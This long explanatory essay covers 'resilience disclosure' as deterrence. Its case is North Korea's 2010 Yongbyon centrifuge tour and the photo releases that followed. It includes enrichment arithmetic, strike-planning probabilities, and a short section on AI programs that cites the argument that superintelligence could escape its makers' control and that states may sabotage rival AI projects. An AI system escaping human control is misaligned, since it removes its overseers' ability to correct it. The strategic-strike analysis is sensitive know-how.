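# Revealing resilience to deter strikes, from North Korea's 2010 centrifuge plant to AI programs

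## Deterring an attack by showing it would fail

A government that fears an attack on one of its strategic programs, such as a plant that makes material for nuclear weapons, normally keeps quiet about the program. Sometimes, though, it lets foreigners look. It may hope they will report that the program is harmless, so that a rival has no reason to bomb it. Revealing facts for this purpose is *reassurance disclosure*. In *resilience disclosure*, the government reveals facts to show that an attack would fail or achieve little, because most of the program would survive or would soon be running again.

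North Korea has given the clearest example of reassurance and, arguably, the founding example of resilience disclosure. The reassurance example is Kumchang-ni, a large underground site that worried American officials in the late 1990s. The heaps of excavated soil led some of them to think it could hold a reactor, according to *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, a profile by the Washington nonprofit NTI, which spells the name differently. North Korea said the site stored food and asked for $300 million to open it, then settled for food aid. Fourteen Americans inspected it in May 1999. The State Department reported, in a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), that they measured and filmed the tunnels and crossed them several times over two days, on a route they chose. They found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed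 equipment, and concluded that the site was not nuclear.

In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a new uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. Some interpret this as a message that bombing Yongbyon would not end the program, because a country able to build such a plant unnoticed could have others elsewhere. Others dispute this interpretation.

Reassuring a rival requires a more complete tour than showing resilience does. The visitors to Kumchang-ni had to see everything, because one locked door would have kept the suspicion alive. A government that wants to show that a strike would fail only has to establish that something important would survive, and keeping some areas closed may even help. Disclosing resilience lowers a rival's expected gain from an attack but, unlike reassurance, leaves the motive in place, so the rival may be convinced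 that a strike would fail and still fear the program as much as before.

### Denial and punishment

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder developed the basic distinction between two kinds of deterrence in a 1959 paper and a 1961 book. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens to harm the attacker in return, while *deterrence by denial* makes the attack unlikely to achieve its aim. Nuclear Policy 101's *Deter Lecture* (2025) defines denial a little more loosely, requiring the attacker to believe that success is out of reach "at anything approaching an acceptable cost". This definition suits the present subject better, because an attacker with unlimited bombs and time could destroy almost any building.

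According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Snyder used denial to mean the ability to stop an enemy from taking territory, and punishment to mean nuclear retaliation. A state that bombs a centrifuge plant wants to destroy the plant, or at least cause a delay of some years, rather than take territory, so denial in this case means keeping the delay short. Resilience disclosure is an attempt at deterrence by denial in this sense. Reassurance disclosure is neither denial nor punishment. In the RAND Corporation's *What Deters and Why* (2018), it would fall under the broader category of dissuasion, which includes steps that make an attack seem unnecessary.

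Snyder also distinguished deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defense, which reduces what the enemy can do. A bunker that nobody abroad knows about provides only defense. It may save the equipment during a raid, but it cannot persuade anyone to call the raid off. For the bunker to deter, its owner has to let the other side learn of it, and the other side's planners can then use what they learn.

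Denial has a large advantage over punishment because people find it easier to believe. In Yamashita's comparison, which builds on Snyder's 1959 paper, threatened punishment would do great damage, but the attacker can doubt that it will come, since the victim may hesitate to start an exchange that could destroy it too. The damage is also hard to estimate in advance. Denial does less damage, but it is much more certain and easier to calculate. It is more certain still with a buried plant, because the protection doesn't depend on a leader's decision after the raid.

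*What Deters and Why* reports another argument of the classic theorists, that a potential attacker can recognize a defender's means of denial more easily than it can guess the defender's intentions. This is true of tank divisions on a border, but much less true of a tunnel's depth or a store of spare machines, which a satellite may never detect, so a defender has reason to disclose them deliberately.

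A state can rely on both kinds of deterrence at once, and *What Deters and Why* finds that few real strategies are purely one or the other. North Korea in 2010 is an example. Hecker (2010), one of the visiting scientists, estimated in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* that the country already had enough plutonium for four to eight primitive bombs. An American planner therefore had to consider both that a strike might miss part of the program and that North Korea might retaliate. Hecker judged a military attack "out of the question", but we cannot tell from such a judgment how much of the restraint came from denial and how much from fear of retaliation. The same problem arises in most cases where no attack happened.

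### Preventive and preemptive attack

Politicians often conflate two kinds of first strike. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 called both "preemption", while RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes them. A *preemptive attack* is made because the enemy's own attack is thought to be imminent. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. A *preventive attack* is made when the attacker sees no immediate danger but would rather fight now than after a rival has become stronger. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, was preventive, and so was the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defense, but usually not a preventive one.

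Attacks on strategic programs are mostly preventive, which helps a defender that can show resilience. RAND identifies two things that make striking first attractive: how certain the threat is, and how much the attacker would gain by striking now instead of waiting. Revealing resilience affects the second, because a raid that delays a program by six months does little about a balance of power that is shifting over a decade. A preemptive attacker may accept a smaller effect. RAND points out that a state expecting war within days may strike merely to make that war less damaging, and for this purpose destroying half of the enemy's missiles could well be worthwhile. Proof that the other half would survive is then a weaker deterrent.

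### Four sources of resilience

A program can owe its resilience to hardening, dispersal, concealment or reconstitution. Lieber and Press, writing in *International Security*, list hardening, concealment and redundancy as the ways in which states protect their nuclear forces. The US Department of Defense's *Space Domain Mission Assurance* (2015), a white paper on protecting satellites, has a longer list and treats reconstitution separately, so that the designer of a system stays responsible for how well it survives by itself. An attacker has little reason to care about this distinction, because the attack achieves very little whether a satellite network survives it or the owner replaces the network within a week.

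*Hardening* means protecting a site against damage, for example by burying it or defending it, as with the reinforced silo around a land-based nuclear missile. Of the four, hardening probably loses the least effectiveness when revealed, because an enemy who knows exactly where the silo is still has to break it open. An owner can safely show that a site is deep, but should keep the thickness of the roof, the type of rock, and the positions of doors and air shafts secret, because these details help a planner choose a weapon and an aiming point. Hardening is difficult to hide anyway, as the soil at Kumchang-ni showed.

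*Dispersal* spreads a capability over several sites so that no single strike removes it. The Department of Defense gives the example of the Global Positioning System (GPS), the satellites that phones and missiles use to find their position. No one satellite or ground station is essential. Losing one makes positions slightly less accurate, and the service begins to fail only after many losses, so an attacker faces a long list of targets that are each fairly cheap to replace. GPS satellites broadcast their own orbits, and the network can tolerate this because it is protected by having many satellites and stations. A country with only four sites is in a weaker position, because revealing all four shows that a raid on one would not be enough but also gives an attacker the target list for a raid on all of them. It can reveal the number of sites without much risk, provided that outsiders will believe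 the number without knowing the locations.

*Concealment* protects a site by keeping the attacker from knowing where it is or what it does. Hecker remarked that the enrichment plant he saw had gone undetected in the middle of Yongbyon's fuel fabrication site, which analysts had watched for years. The Department of Defense adds deception, which may lead an enemy to leave the real target alone or waste an attack on the wrong one. Revealing a site destroys this protection. An owner can at most reveal one hidden site to suggest that there are others, which protect the program only while they stay hidden.

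*Reconstitution* is rebuilding a capability after an attack, and its speed determines how long a strike delays the owner. The Department of Defense gives the example of launching replacements for destroyed satellites. Its white paper says that the faster an owner can rebuild, the less the original system needs to withstand, although it always needs some protection. Showing skill is fairly safe, because a visitor who sees that local engineers designed and built a machine learns that they could build it again if it were bombed. Showing the stock of spare parts and the factory that makes them is riskier, because it gives an attacker more places to strike. An attacker willing to kill the engineers can target them too.

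### What uranium enrichment is

Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in weight. Only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Because the two isotopes are chemically identical, a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than one percent.

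Today's plants enrich uranium with centrifuges. The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, explains in its guide *Uranium Enrichment* that operators first convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a tall cylinder whose rotor spins at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, and the lighter ones collect nearer the center. One stream of gas leaves the machine slightly richer in uranium-235, and another leaves slightly poorer. Because a single centrifuge achieves so little, engineers pipe hundreds or thousands of them together into a *cascade*, in which each stage further enriches the gas from the stage before.

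Low-enriched uranium contains less than 20 percent uranium-235, and ordinary reactor fuel contains between 3 and 5 percent, according to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Anything above 20 percent counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent or more. Going from 5 to 90 percent takes relatively little extra work, because making reactor fuel already removes most of the unwanted material. According to the World Nuclear Association, a tonne of natural uranium yields 120 or 130 kilograms of reactor fuel, or 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade material, so the later stages handle only a fraction of the original mass. A plant that makes reactor fuel could therefore always be used to make uranium for bombs, whatever its owner intends.

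Centrifuges also made enrichment easier to protect. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pushed the gas through hundreds of filters and used about fifty times as much electricity for the same amount of enrichment. Centrifuges are economical on a smaller scale, and a hall of them can fit inside an ordinary industrial building or a tunnel. Rebuilding a lost hall depends on parts that are hard to make, including, on Hecker's list, maraging steel (a very strong alloy), ring magnets, special bearings and frequency converters. A state that produces these at home can recover from a strike much sooner than one that has to smuggle them in.

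### What an AI program consists of

An advanced AI program depends first of all on *compute*, meaning the specialized chips, data centers and power used to train and run AI models. A large data center holds many thousands of chips, with the cooling and fast cabling that let them work as one machine. The biggest sites draw as much electricity as a city. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the strategic importance of AI chips to that of uranium in the nuclear age.

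Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it, over weeks or months, until it performs well. The finished numbers are the *model weights*, a file that its owner can copy and run wherever there are enough suitable chips. A program also needs researchers and engineers who know how to carry out a large training run and what to do when it goes wrong.

Some of these parts are more exposed than others. A data center is large, fixed in place and dependent on its power supply, and replacing its chips takes money and time. The weights of a finished model fit on a few storage drives, so destroying one copy accomplishes nothing if another exists. Enriched uranium can't be copied, so a program that loses some has to make more. But weights need chips to run on, so a program that kept its weights and lost its data centers would still have its past work but could do little with it.

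Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could give one state lasting dominance or escape its makers' control. Because either outcome would endanger every other state, they expect states to consider sabotaging a rival's AI program. The methods they foresee range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

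## What North Korea showed at Yongbyon in 2010 and has shown since

On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker and two Stanford colleagues, John W. Lewis and Robert Carlin, into a building full of centrifuges at Yongbyon. Hecker had directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, and this was his seventh trip to North Korea since 2004. On the first six, officials had denied that the country was enriching uranium.

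### A hurried tour

North Korea had announced in September 2009 that its enrichment experiments had succeeded, and Hecker asked to see the technology as well as the main nuclear sites. Jack Pritchard, a former US envoy who visited the country in early November 2010, apparently urged the North Koreans to agree, according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (2010). The day before the tour, the diplomat Ri Gun promised Hecker "very big news", according to *2010*, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' web page about the trip.

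The chief process engineer at Yongbyon said at the outset that the staff had not wanted to show the plant, but their superiors had told them to. The hosts had planned three and a half hours for the whole complex, including lunch. They volunteered nothing, answered as little as they could and hurried the visitors along, so most of the figures in Hecker's report come from persistent questioning. The visitors could take photographs only at the guest house.

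The first stop was a construction pit for a small light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, which runs on low-enriched uranium. Yongbyon's existing reactor uses unenriched metal fuel, so North Korea had no peaceful use for an enrichment plant until it decided to build the light-water reactor. The second stop was a building about 100 meters long at the fuel fabrication site. The visitors climbed to a second-floor control room, where they could look down through windows at the centrifuges.

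### What the visitors saw and what their hosts said

Hecker had expected a few dozen centrifuges at most. He saw two long halls, one on each side of the control room. Three double rows of centrifuges ran the length of each hall. He estimated there were more than a thousand, each about 20 centimeters wide and 1.8 meters tall, with a smooth aluminum casing. The control room had flat screens and digital displays and would have fit in a modern American plant, whereas Yongbyon's older control rooms reminded him of the 1950s.

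The engineer said the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades. This is physically plausible, though tight, since a thousand machines in six 50-meter rows would stand about 30 centimeters apart, center to center. He also gave the plant's capacity as 8,000 kilograms of separative work a year, which Hecker considered the most important detail of the visit.

A separative work unit (SWU) measures how much isotope separation a plant performs. The standard formula is

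SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

P, T and F are the kilograms of enriched product, depleted leftovers (tails) and natural uranium feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The engineer said the product averaged 3.5 percent uranium-235 and the tails 0.27 percent. At those levels, a kilogram of reactor fuel takes about 4.6 units of work, and a kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 200. The stated capacity would therefore yield about 1.7 tonnes of reactor fuel or 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. Hecker estimated up to 2 tonnes or up to 40 kilograms. The new reactor would hold 4 tonnes of fuel, so a plant of this size suited it well.

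The engineer's figures agree with one another, but they depend on how good the centrifuges were. Eight thousand units from 2,000 machines means four units each, several times what Iran's centrifuges achieved at the time. That output requires rotors strong enough to spin very fast. The engineer said, when pressed, that the rotors contained iron, and Hecker took this to mean maraging steel. In 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024), Carlin and Hecker acknowledged that estimates of North Korean enrichment still depended on this assumption. If the rotors were aluminum, the estimates are four times too high, and the plant could have made only about 10 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year.

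The visitors also could not tell whether the plant was running. The hosts insisted it was, and nothing the Americans saw contradicted them, but new cascades of this size usually take much longer to get running. The engineer claimed North Korea had made every component itself, but gave no concrete answer when Hecker asked about the bearings and the machines needed to form the rotors. He said the site produced its own uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, but did not let Hecker see where.

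Hecker warned a senior official that foreigners would worry about the plant making bomb material. The official replied that anyone could tell from the control room monitors that the cascades were set up for low-enriched uranium, and that in any case foreigners "can think what they want". The hosts had taken Hecker past those monitors too quickly for him to read them.

### From one plant to others

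The plant was an easy target. It stood above ground in a complex that satellites had photographed for years, and it had a conspicuous bright blue roof, as Hecker wrote in *Redefining denuclearization in North Korea* (2010). He had been inside the same building in February 2008 to check that North Korea had disabled its fuel-rod workshop under a disarmament agreement. Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010), a blog post published when the news broke, called the choice of building "brazen".

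One air raid could have wrecked the centrifuge plant. If the 2010 tour conveyed that bombing would be futile, it did so through what an expert would infer about the rest of the program. That inference has several steps, some much firmer than others.

Hecker's hosts said that construction had started in April 2009 and finished a few days before his visit, a span of about nineteen months. Iran had taken some twenty years to procure, build and run cascades of comparable size. Hecker did not believe that North Korea had started from nothing in 2009, and he could be fairly sure that the machines had not been in this building much earlier, because he had seen it in 2008. The North Koreans must therefore have assembled and tested centrifuges somewhere else. This inference is the strongest step in the argument, and some physical evidence also supported it. American analysts had found minute traces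 of highly enriched uranium on aluminum tubes and production records that North Korea handed over in 2008, although such traces can also come from imported equipment.

It's harder to say whether the other site was still in use in November 2010. In *What I Found in North Korea* (2010), published on 9 December, Hecker thought the North Koreans had most likely run the equipment elsewhere and then moved it to Yongbyon. Eleven days later, in *Redefining denuclearization*, he thought they had likely proved the design at an undisclosed site and then duplicated it. If North Korea moved the machines, the old site might have been empty, and bombing Yongbyon could have destroyed most of the program. The original cascades were probably still running if it duplicated them.

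Hecker had a separate reason to think a second plant existed. A government that wanted uranium for bombs would be unlikely to make it in a building that foreigners had inspected before and then invite more foreigners to see it. He concluded that the Yongbyon plant was probably for reactor fuel and that a parallel plant, able to make bomb material, was "highly likely" to exist elsewhere. This argument assumes that North Korea wanted uranium bombs, which was reasonable given its long and secret pursuit of enrichment.

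An attacker would also have had to find the second plant, when nobody had noticed the first. The best clues to the program had been North Korea's purchases abroad and its dealings with Pakistan. The CIA used such clues to estimate in 2002 that North Korea could be making two uranium bombs a year by mid-decade, but it had grown less confident by 2007. Analysts can use purchases of steel and magnets to estimate roughly how many centrifuges a country might build, but not to locate the plant.

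The weakest step was the last one, inferring from the one plant that North Korea could build another after a raid. Hecker thought that North Korean specialists had assembled the centrifuges themselves and made them work, so the skill already existed in the country. But he wrote in both December essays that North Korea could not expand its capacity "at will", because it had to import key materials and parts. The same dependence would have slowed any rebuilding. A visitor to Yongbyon could therefore be fairly confident that a raid would miss something, but much less confident that North Korea could quickly replace what was destroyed.

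### Why North Korea showed the plant

Hecker wrote in *Redefining denuclearization* that North Korea "wanted the world to know" and that he and his colleagues were "credible messengers" who could confirm that the centrifuges existed and were modern. The day after the tour, he sent two American envoys a memo, *Quick-look heads up about DPRK visit* (2010). He published his trip report a week later, and on 23 November he and Carlin briefed Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state. None of this settles what North Korea wanted the world to conclude.

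Hecker suggested that one purpose was to show a second way to make bombs. North Korea had made its few weapons from plutonium, but its plutonium reactor had been shut since July 2007. He thought the government must have known that nobody would believe the 2009 starting date. By showing experts a plant that so plainly contradicted the official story, it could hint that it was able to make highly enriched uranium without admitting that it had been trying to for years. This hint and the message that bombing would fail depend on the same reasoning about earlier, hidden work, but the hint is about North Korea's ability to make more bombs.

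The hosts said they wanted electricity. Under a 1994 agreement, the United States had promised North Korea two large light-water reactors in return for a freeze on its plutonium program, but North Korea never received them. A senior official told the visitors that the country had decided to build its own. Hecker believed the interest was real, because North Korea had sought such reactors since 1985, and the new plant was about the right size to fuel one. Showing the plant alongside the reactor site gave North Korea a public justification for enrichment. North Korea might also have hoped to convince international inspectors that the plant was peaceful. Carlin and Hecker recalled in 38 North that the inspectors' return still seemed possible in 2010, and that North Korea would have gained from proving this to them.

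To that extent, the visit was an attempt to reassure through disclosure, though a poor one. Unlike the inspectors at Kumchang-ni, Hecker's party had only a few hours and saw only what their guides let them see. The tour proved that North Korea could enrich uranium, but the visitors had to take the country's word that the purpose was peaceful, so the United States had more to worry about than before.

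Bargaining leverage is another plausible motive, and the one Hecker emphasized most in *What I Found in North Korea*. He described the unveiling as part of "a calculated plan", begun around the change of American president in early 2009, to turn the diplomatic situation in North Korea's favor. That year North Korea launched a long-range rocket, quit the Six-Party Talks (negotiations over its nuclear program with South Korea, the United States, China, Japan and Russia), tested a second bomb and began work on the plant. In any later negotiation, it could offer to give up its plutonium program but insist on keeping enrichment, which was easier to defend as peaceful.

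In *North Korea in 2011*, Hecker and Carlin judged that progress on the nuclear program had strengthened North Korea's hand by the time it agreed to return to talks. But they also found the United States and South Korea reluctant to talk, partly because North Korea had deceived them with its secret enrichment program. Stephen Bosworth, the American envoy for North Korea, had seemed unimpressed when the news came out. In his *Remarks Following Meeting with Foreign Minister Kim Sung-hwan* (2010), he called it disappointing and one more in a series of provocative moves.

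The tour may also have been meant to discredit sanctions. The United Nations had prohibited nuclear assistance to North Korea, but the country had a modern plant, much of it probably made with smuggled parts. In his trip report, Hecker called tighter sanctions "a dead end", partly because of what he had seen. But he also took the plant as proof that North Korea depended on imports, and in December he urged governments to do more to shut down its smuggling network.

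There is little evidence that North Korea showed the plant to deter an air strike. Its leaders had reason to fear one, since American officials had drawn up a plan to bomb Yongbyon in 1994, and they could foresee that experts would suspect other plants. But in his trip report and December essays, Hecker never says the visit was meant to deter a strike, and none of the North Koreans he quotes mentions an attack on the plant. The officials described the building as the first stage of their enrichment work and did not mention any other plants. They also showed no stock of spare parts or centrifuge factory, although either would have made it more believable that the program could recover from a raid.

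The choice of building also suggests that North Korea had little fear of a raid. It put 2,000 centrifuges, full of parts that it struggled to buy, in a blue-roofed building at its best-known nuclear complex. A government that expected to be bombed would more likely have put them in a tunnel. North Korea's leaders may have already felt safe because they could retaliate against South Korea. If so, they had little need to persuade anyone that a strike would fail.

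The tour did not change Hecker's view of the military options. He wrote that the plant did not fundamentally alter the security calculus of the United States or its allies. But the tour did give Americans a reason to think that bombing Yongbyon would leave part of the program intact. It counts as resilience disclosure only if North Korea intended to give them that reason, and the evidence that it did is only circumstantial.

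### Kim Jong Un's photographs, 2024 to 2026

North Korea never gave foreigners a second tour. It doubled the size of the plant by 2013, according to Carlin and Hecker, and satellites could follow the work from outside. On 13 September 2024, North Korean state media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, walking among centrifuges at an undisclosed site.

Carlin and Hecker could see that it was a different hall. The machines had many more small pipes, probably for cooling, which suggested that their rotors spun faster and might be made of composite material. NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) reported that its analysts and a team at the James Martin Center had compared the photographs with satellite images and found a likely match at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Some specialists had long suspected that Kangson was an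 enrichment site, while others still disagreed. Carlin and Hecker thought the hall was almost certainly outside Yongbyon but did not commit to Kangson as the location.

The match supports the conclusion Hecker drew in 2010. Arms Control Wonk's *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* lists Kangson as completed in 2003, with room for 24 cascades and 3,936 centrifuges. If this is right, a site with room for about twice as many centrifuges as the Yongbyon plant already existed when Hecker visited. Nobody outside North Korea knows how many centrifuges had been installed at Kangson by then.

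North Korea released a second set of photographs on 29 January 2025, again without giving a location. South Korean officials placed the hall in these photographs at Yongbyon, according to The Korea Daily's *South Korea assesses North Korea’s newly unveiled HEU facility* (2025). The first release came shortly before the American presidential election and the second just after Donald Trump's inauguration, and the newspaper took this timing as a sign of growing pressure on Washington.

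On 3 June 2026, state media published photographs of Kim at a newly commissioned plant. He said that North Korea's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years, as Davenport reported in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026). State media did not name the site, but satellite images had shown a new building going up at Yongbyon since December 2024. Five days after the photographs appeared, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, said that the interior they showed was consistent with that building.

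In a report dated 28 August, the IAEA compared the photographs with satellite images and identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment facility, with centrifuges on both floors and room for up to 28 cascades (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). The IAEA also found signs that an annex built at Kangson in 2024 had started operating in January (The Star, *New nuclear facilities emerge*, 2026).

In November the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, announced that North Korea was extending the plant Hecker had visited. *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (ABC News, 2026) quoted him as saying that the work had begun in mid-September and that the exterior was complete by late October. North Korea had not advertised the extension, but analysts at the news service NK Pro had found it in September, according to *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean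 nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026).

A week after Grossi's statement, on 25 November, Kim visited a nuclear materials production base, a factory for nuclear-powered equipment and the nuclear weapons institute. Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader inspects nuclear materials production sites* (2026), based on the North Korean state news agency's account, gives no location and no number of centrifuges. Kim said that North Korea's enemies were building up their nuclear forces and called this a long-term threat. The article does not mention an attack on the plants or how they would survive one.

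Carlin and Hecker interpreted the 2024 photographs similarly. Kim had spoken at the site about making material for tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller warheads that North Korea would use against targets in South Korea or Japan. They thought he wanted Washington to believe he had more than enough of these, so that the United States would stay out of a war in Korea. On this view, he showed the centrifuges because they would supply the warheads, and his strategy was deterrence by punishment. In their view, he was also preparing his own population for higher tension, a purpose that the 2010 visit by Hecker's small party of foreigners could hardly have served.

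### What outsiders could learn from each display

| Display | Who carried the news | Location | What outsiders could estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | Three American visitors, without photographs | Yongbyon | 2,000 centrifuges and up to 40 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, from figures the hosts gave |
| September 2024 | State media photographs | Undisclosed, probably Kangson | Changes in machine design and spacing |
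| January 2025 | State media photographs | Undisclosed, Yongbyon according to Seoul | Closer spacing than in older halls |
| June 2026 | State media photographs | Undisclosed, Yongbyon according to the IAEA | 28 cascades, with between 4,600 and 9,200 centrifuges |
| November 2026 | State media report | Undisclosed | No figures in Xinhua's account |

In 2010 North Korea needed witnesses whom Americans would believe, because many foreigners would have dismissed a modern centrifuge plant claimed only by state media. One official reminded Hecker that "no one believed us, including you" when the government announced in 2009 its plans for a reactor and enrichment. By 2026 analysts had good enough satellite images to check the photographs, so Kim could do without foreign guests. This also let him avoid their questions. Hecker had learned the plant's stated capacity and something about its rotors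 by pressing an engineer.

Photographs have a different advantage in that any number of people can measure them. The 2024 and 2025 pictures gave outside analysts an unprecedented amount of information, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment*. Analysts could work out how closely North Korea packed its machines and apply the result to the floor area of buildings they had seen only from above. The Arms Control Wonk analysis did this for the new Yongbyon building before anyone had seen inside. It estimated that the building could hold up to 32 cascades and could produce between 73 and 98 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year.

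The June 2026 photographs allowed a closer count, but analysts' estimates still differed by a factor of two. A study by VERTIC, a London group that works on treaty verification, found 28 cascades and about 9,184 centrifuges, enough for some 160 kilograms a year, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. An expert cited in 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) also counted 28 cascades but only about 4,600 centrifuges. The first estimate implies 328 centrifuges per cascade and the second about 164, the same number as in the Arms Control Wonk figures for Kangson. Financial News (2026) reported that the IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges there were, how well they worked or how much they were running.

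On any of these estimates, the program has grown enormously. *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) cites VERTIC's estimate that the country's total capacity is about 90,900 SWU a year, enough for some 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, compared with the 8,000 SWU a year the engineer claimed in 2010. Hecker's main reason for doubting that North Korea could rebuild was his doubt that it could expand at will, which now looks less justified. The new plant took roughly eighteen months from the start of construction to Kim's visit. If it is fully equipped, a raid that destroyed one such plant might set production back by about that long, provided the supply of parts survived.

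The later displays also made it much clearer that North Korea has more than one site. Analysts inferred a second site in 2010, and in 2026 the IAEA describes plants operating at both Yongbyon and Kangson. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that North Korea had four enrichment facilities, and CSIS (2026), a Washington research institute, cites a later statement in which he named the town of Kusong as a third location. The photographs do not reveal any previously unsuspected site. ABC News' *What to know about North Korea's unveiling of its uranium enrichment facility*, on the 2024 pictures, reported that North Korea was unlikely to send Kim to a hidden plant for publicity because foreigners follow his movements closely.

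The known part of the program is still quite concentrated. By VERTIC's figures, the new building at Yongbyon accounts for about 43 percent of the country's capacity to make weapons-grade uranium. Carlin and Hecker estimated in 2024 that the older halls there could make another 80 kilograms a year. Together, these estimates put nearly two thirds of the national total inside one complex, in buildings that satellites can see, though the sum is rough because the two teams made different assumptions. A raid on Yongbyon today would destroy far more than it would have in 2010, but it would leave Kangson and anything North Korea has kept hidden.

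## How visible resilience changes an attacker's decision

A government thinking about a preventive strike has to weigh the delay it would gain against what the raid would cost. In a simple model, it attacks if

p × D × v > C

where p is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the delay in years that a successful strike causes, v is the value to the attacker of each year of delay, and C is the cost. The cost includes lost aircraft and crews, political damage abroad, and whatever the victim does in retaliation. Dividing C by v gives the break-even delay. If the attacker thinks the costs are as bad as 3.5 years of delay would be good, it should strike only if it expects to gain more than 3.5 years.

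Nobody can measure v or C precisely, but published assessments weigh the same things. The Iran Project's *Weighing Benefits and Costs of Military Action Against Iran*, which a group of former American officials and security experts signed in 2012, estimated that several weeks of American attacks on hundreds of targets could set Iran's nuclear program back by up to four years, and that an Israeli attack might set it back by up to two. The costs it listed included Iranian missile attacks, raids by allied militias, higher oil prices and a greater likelihood that Iran would eventually build a bomb.

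### Why delay is the measure of success

The model counts delay rather than destruction because a determined owner can rebuild. The official American aim in 2012 was to prevent an Iranian bomb altogether. The Iran Project thought air strikes were unlikely to achieve this, and suspected that some officials would privately settle for delay. When the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, Reuters' *Sneak Bombings, Murdering Scientists Delay but Not Stop Nuke Development* (2025) still reported a widely held view that such attacks can delay a program but not kill it.

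Besides construction time, the delay depends on how long the owner takes to decide what to rebuild and where, and on whether foreign suppliers withdraw. Iraq took about a year to decide after Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, according to an analysis by the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, note that France refused to help Iraq's program after the raid. They expected bombing Iran to cause less delay of this kind, because Iran relied less on foreign help and had the skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly.

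Destroying a plant can also delay a weapon by much less than the time it takes to replace the plant. The Iran Project estimated that Iran would need one to four months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and up to two years to build a warhead that a missile could reliably carry. Suppose the warhead took the full two years and engineers could work on it while others rebuilt the enrichment plants. Iran could then spend eighteen months rebuilding and four months enriching and still have its uranium before the warhead was ready, so the raid would not have delayed the weapon.

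### Which term each kind of protection changes

Hardening lowers p. In *Osirak Redux?*, Raas and Long (2006) worked out what Israel would need to destroy the centrifuge halls at Natanz in Iran, which lay under 8 to 23 meters of earth and concrete. They assumed that aircraft would drop 5,000-pound guided bombs in pairs, the second into the crater left by the first, and that each pair had about a 50 percent chance of getting through. To get three explosions in each of two halls, they allowed six pairs per hall. Six pairs would produce three explosions on average, but if the pairs succeed or fail independently, both halls get at least three only 43 percent of the time. Raas and Long suggested also aiming smaller bombs at the same points, which would raise the chance per point to more than 75 percent and the chance for both halls to more than 90 percent. An attacker can therefore overcome some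 hardening by sending more aircraft, so hardening also raises C.

Dispersing a program across more sites reduces the chance that an attacker destroys all of it, but not the share destroyed on average. If an attacker has an 80 percent chance of destroying each site, the chance of destroying everything falls from 80 percent with one site to 11 percent with ten of equal size, while the average share that survives stays at 20 percent. This matters most when the owner can manage with a small remainder. Raas and Long pointed out that Iran could have gone on enriching uranium, slowly, with fewer than 1,000 of the 50,000 centrifuges planned for Natanz, so an attacker had to destroy more than 98 percent of them. Extra sites also make a raid harder. Fuhrmann and Kreps attribute Israel's success against Iraq and Syria partly to the fact that each had concentrated its facilities in one place.

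Concealment reduces p to zero for the hidden site because an attacker can't aim at it. In the journal version of their paper, Raas and Long (2007) concluded that precision weapons could reliably hit hard and deeply buried targets, so the main limit on such strikes was knowing where the sites were. An owner can still dig deeper, so this conclusion may not hold for every tunnel.

Reconstitution lowers D. None of the four affects v, which depends on how dangerous the attacker thinks the program is. Reassurance disclosure is meant to lower v, and a threat of punishment to raise C.

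### Four known sites and a hidden one

Suppose a program has four known sites of equal size, and an attacker has a 0.8 chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all four is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. The chance that exactly one survives is also 0.41. On average, 20 percent of capacity survives.

Independence is a strong assumption, because all four tunnels might be in the same kind of rock, and the attacker's bombs would then either work on all of them or on none. In that case, the chance of destroying all four would be 80 percent, although the average share of tunnels surviving would still be 20 percent.

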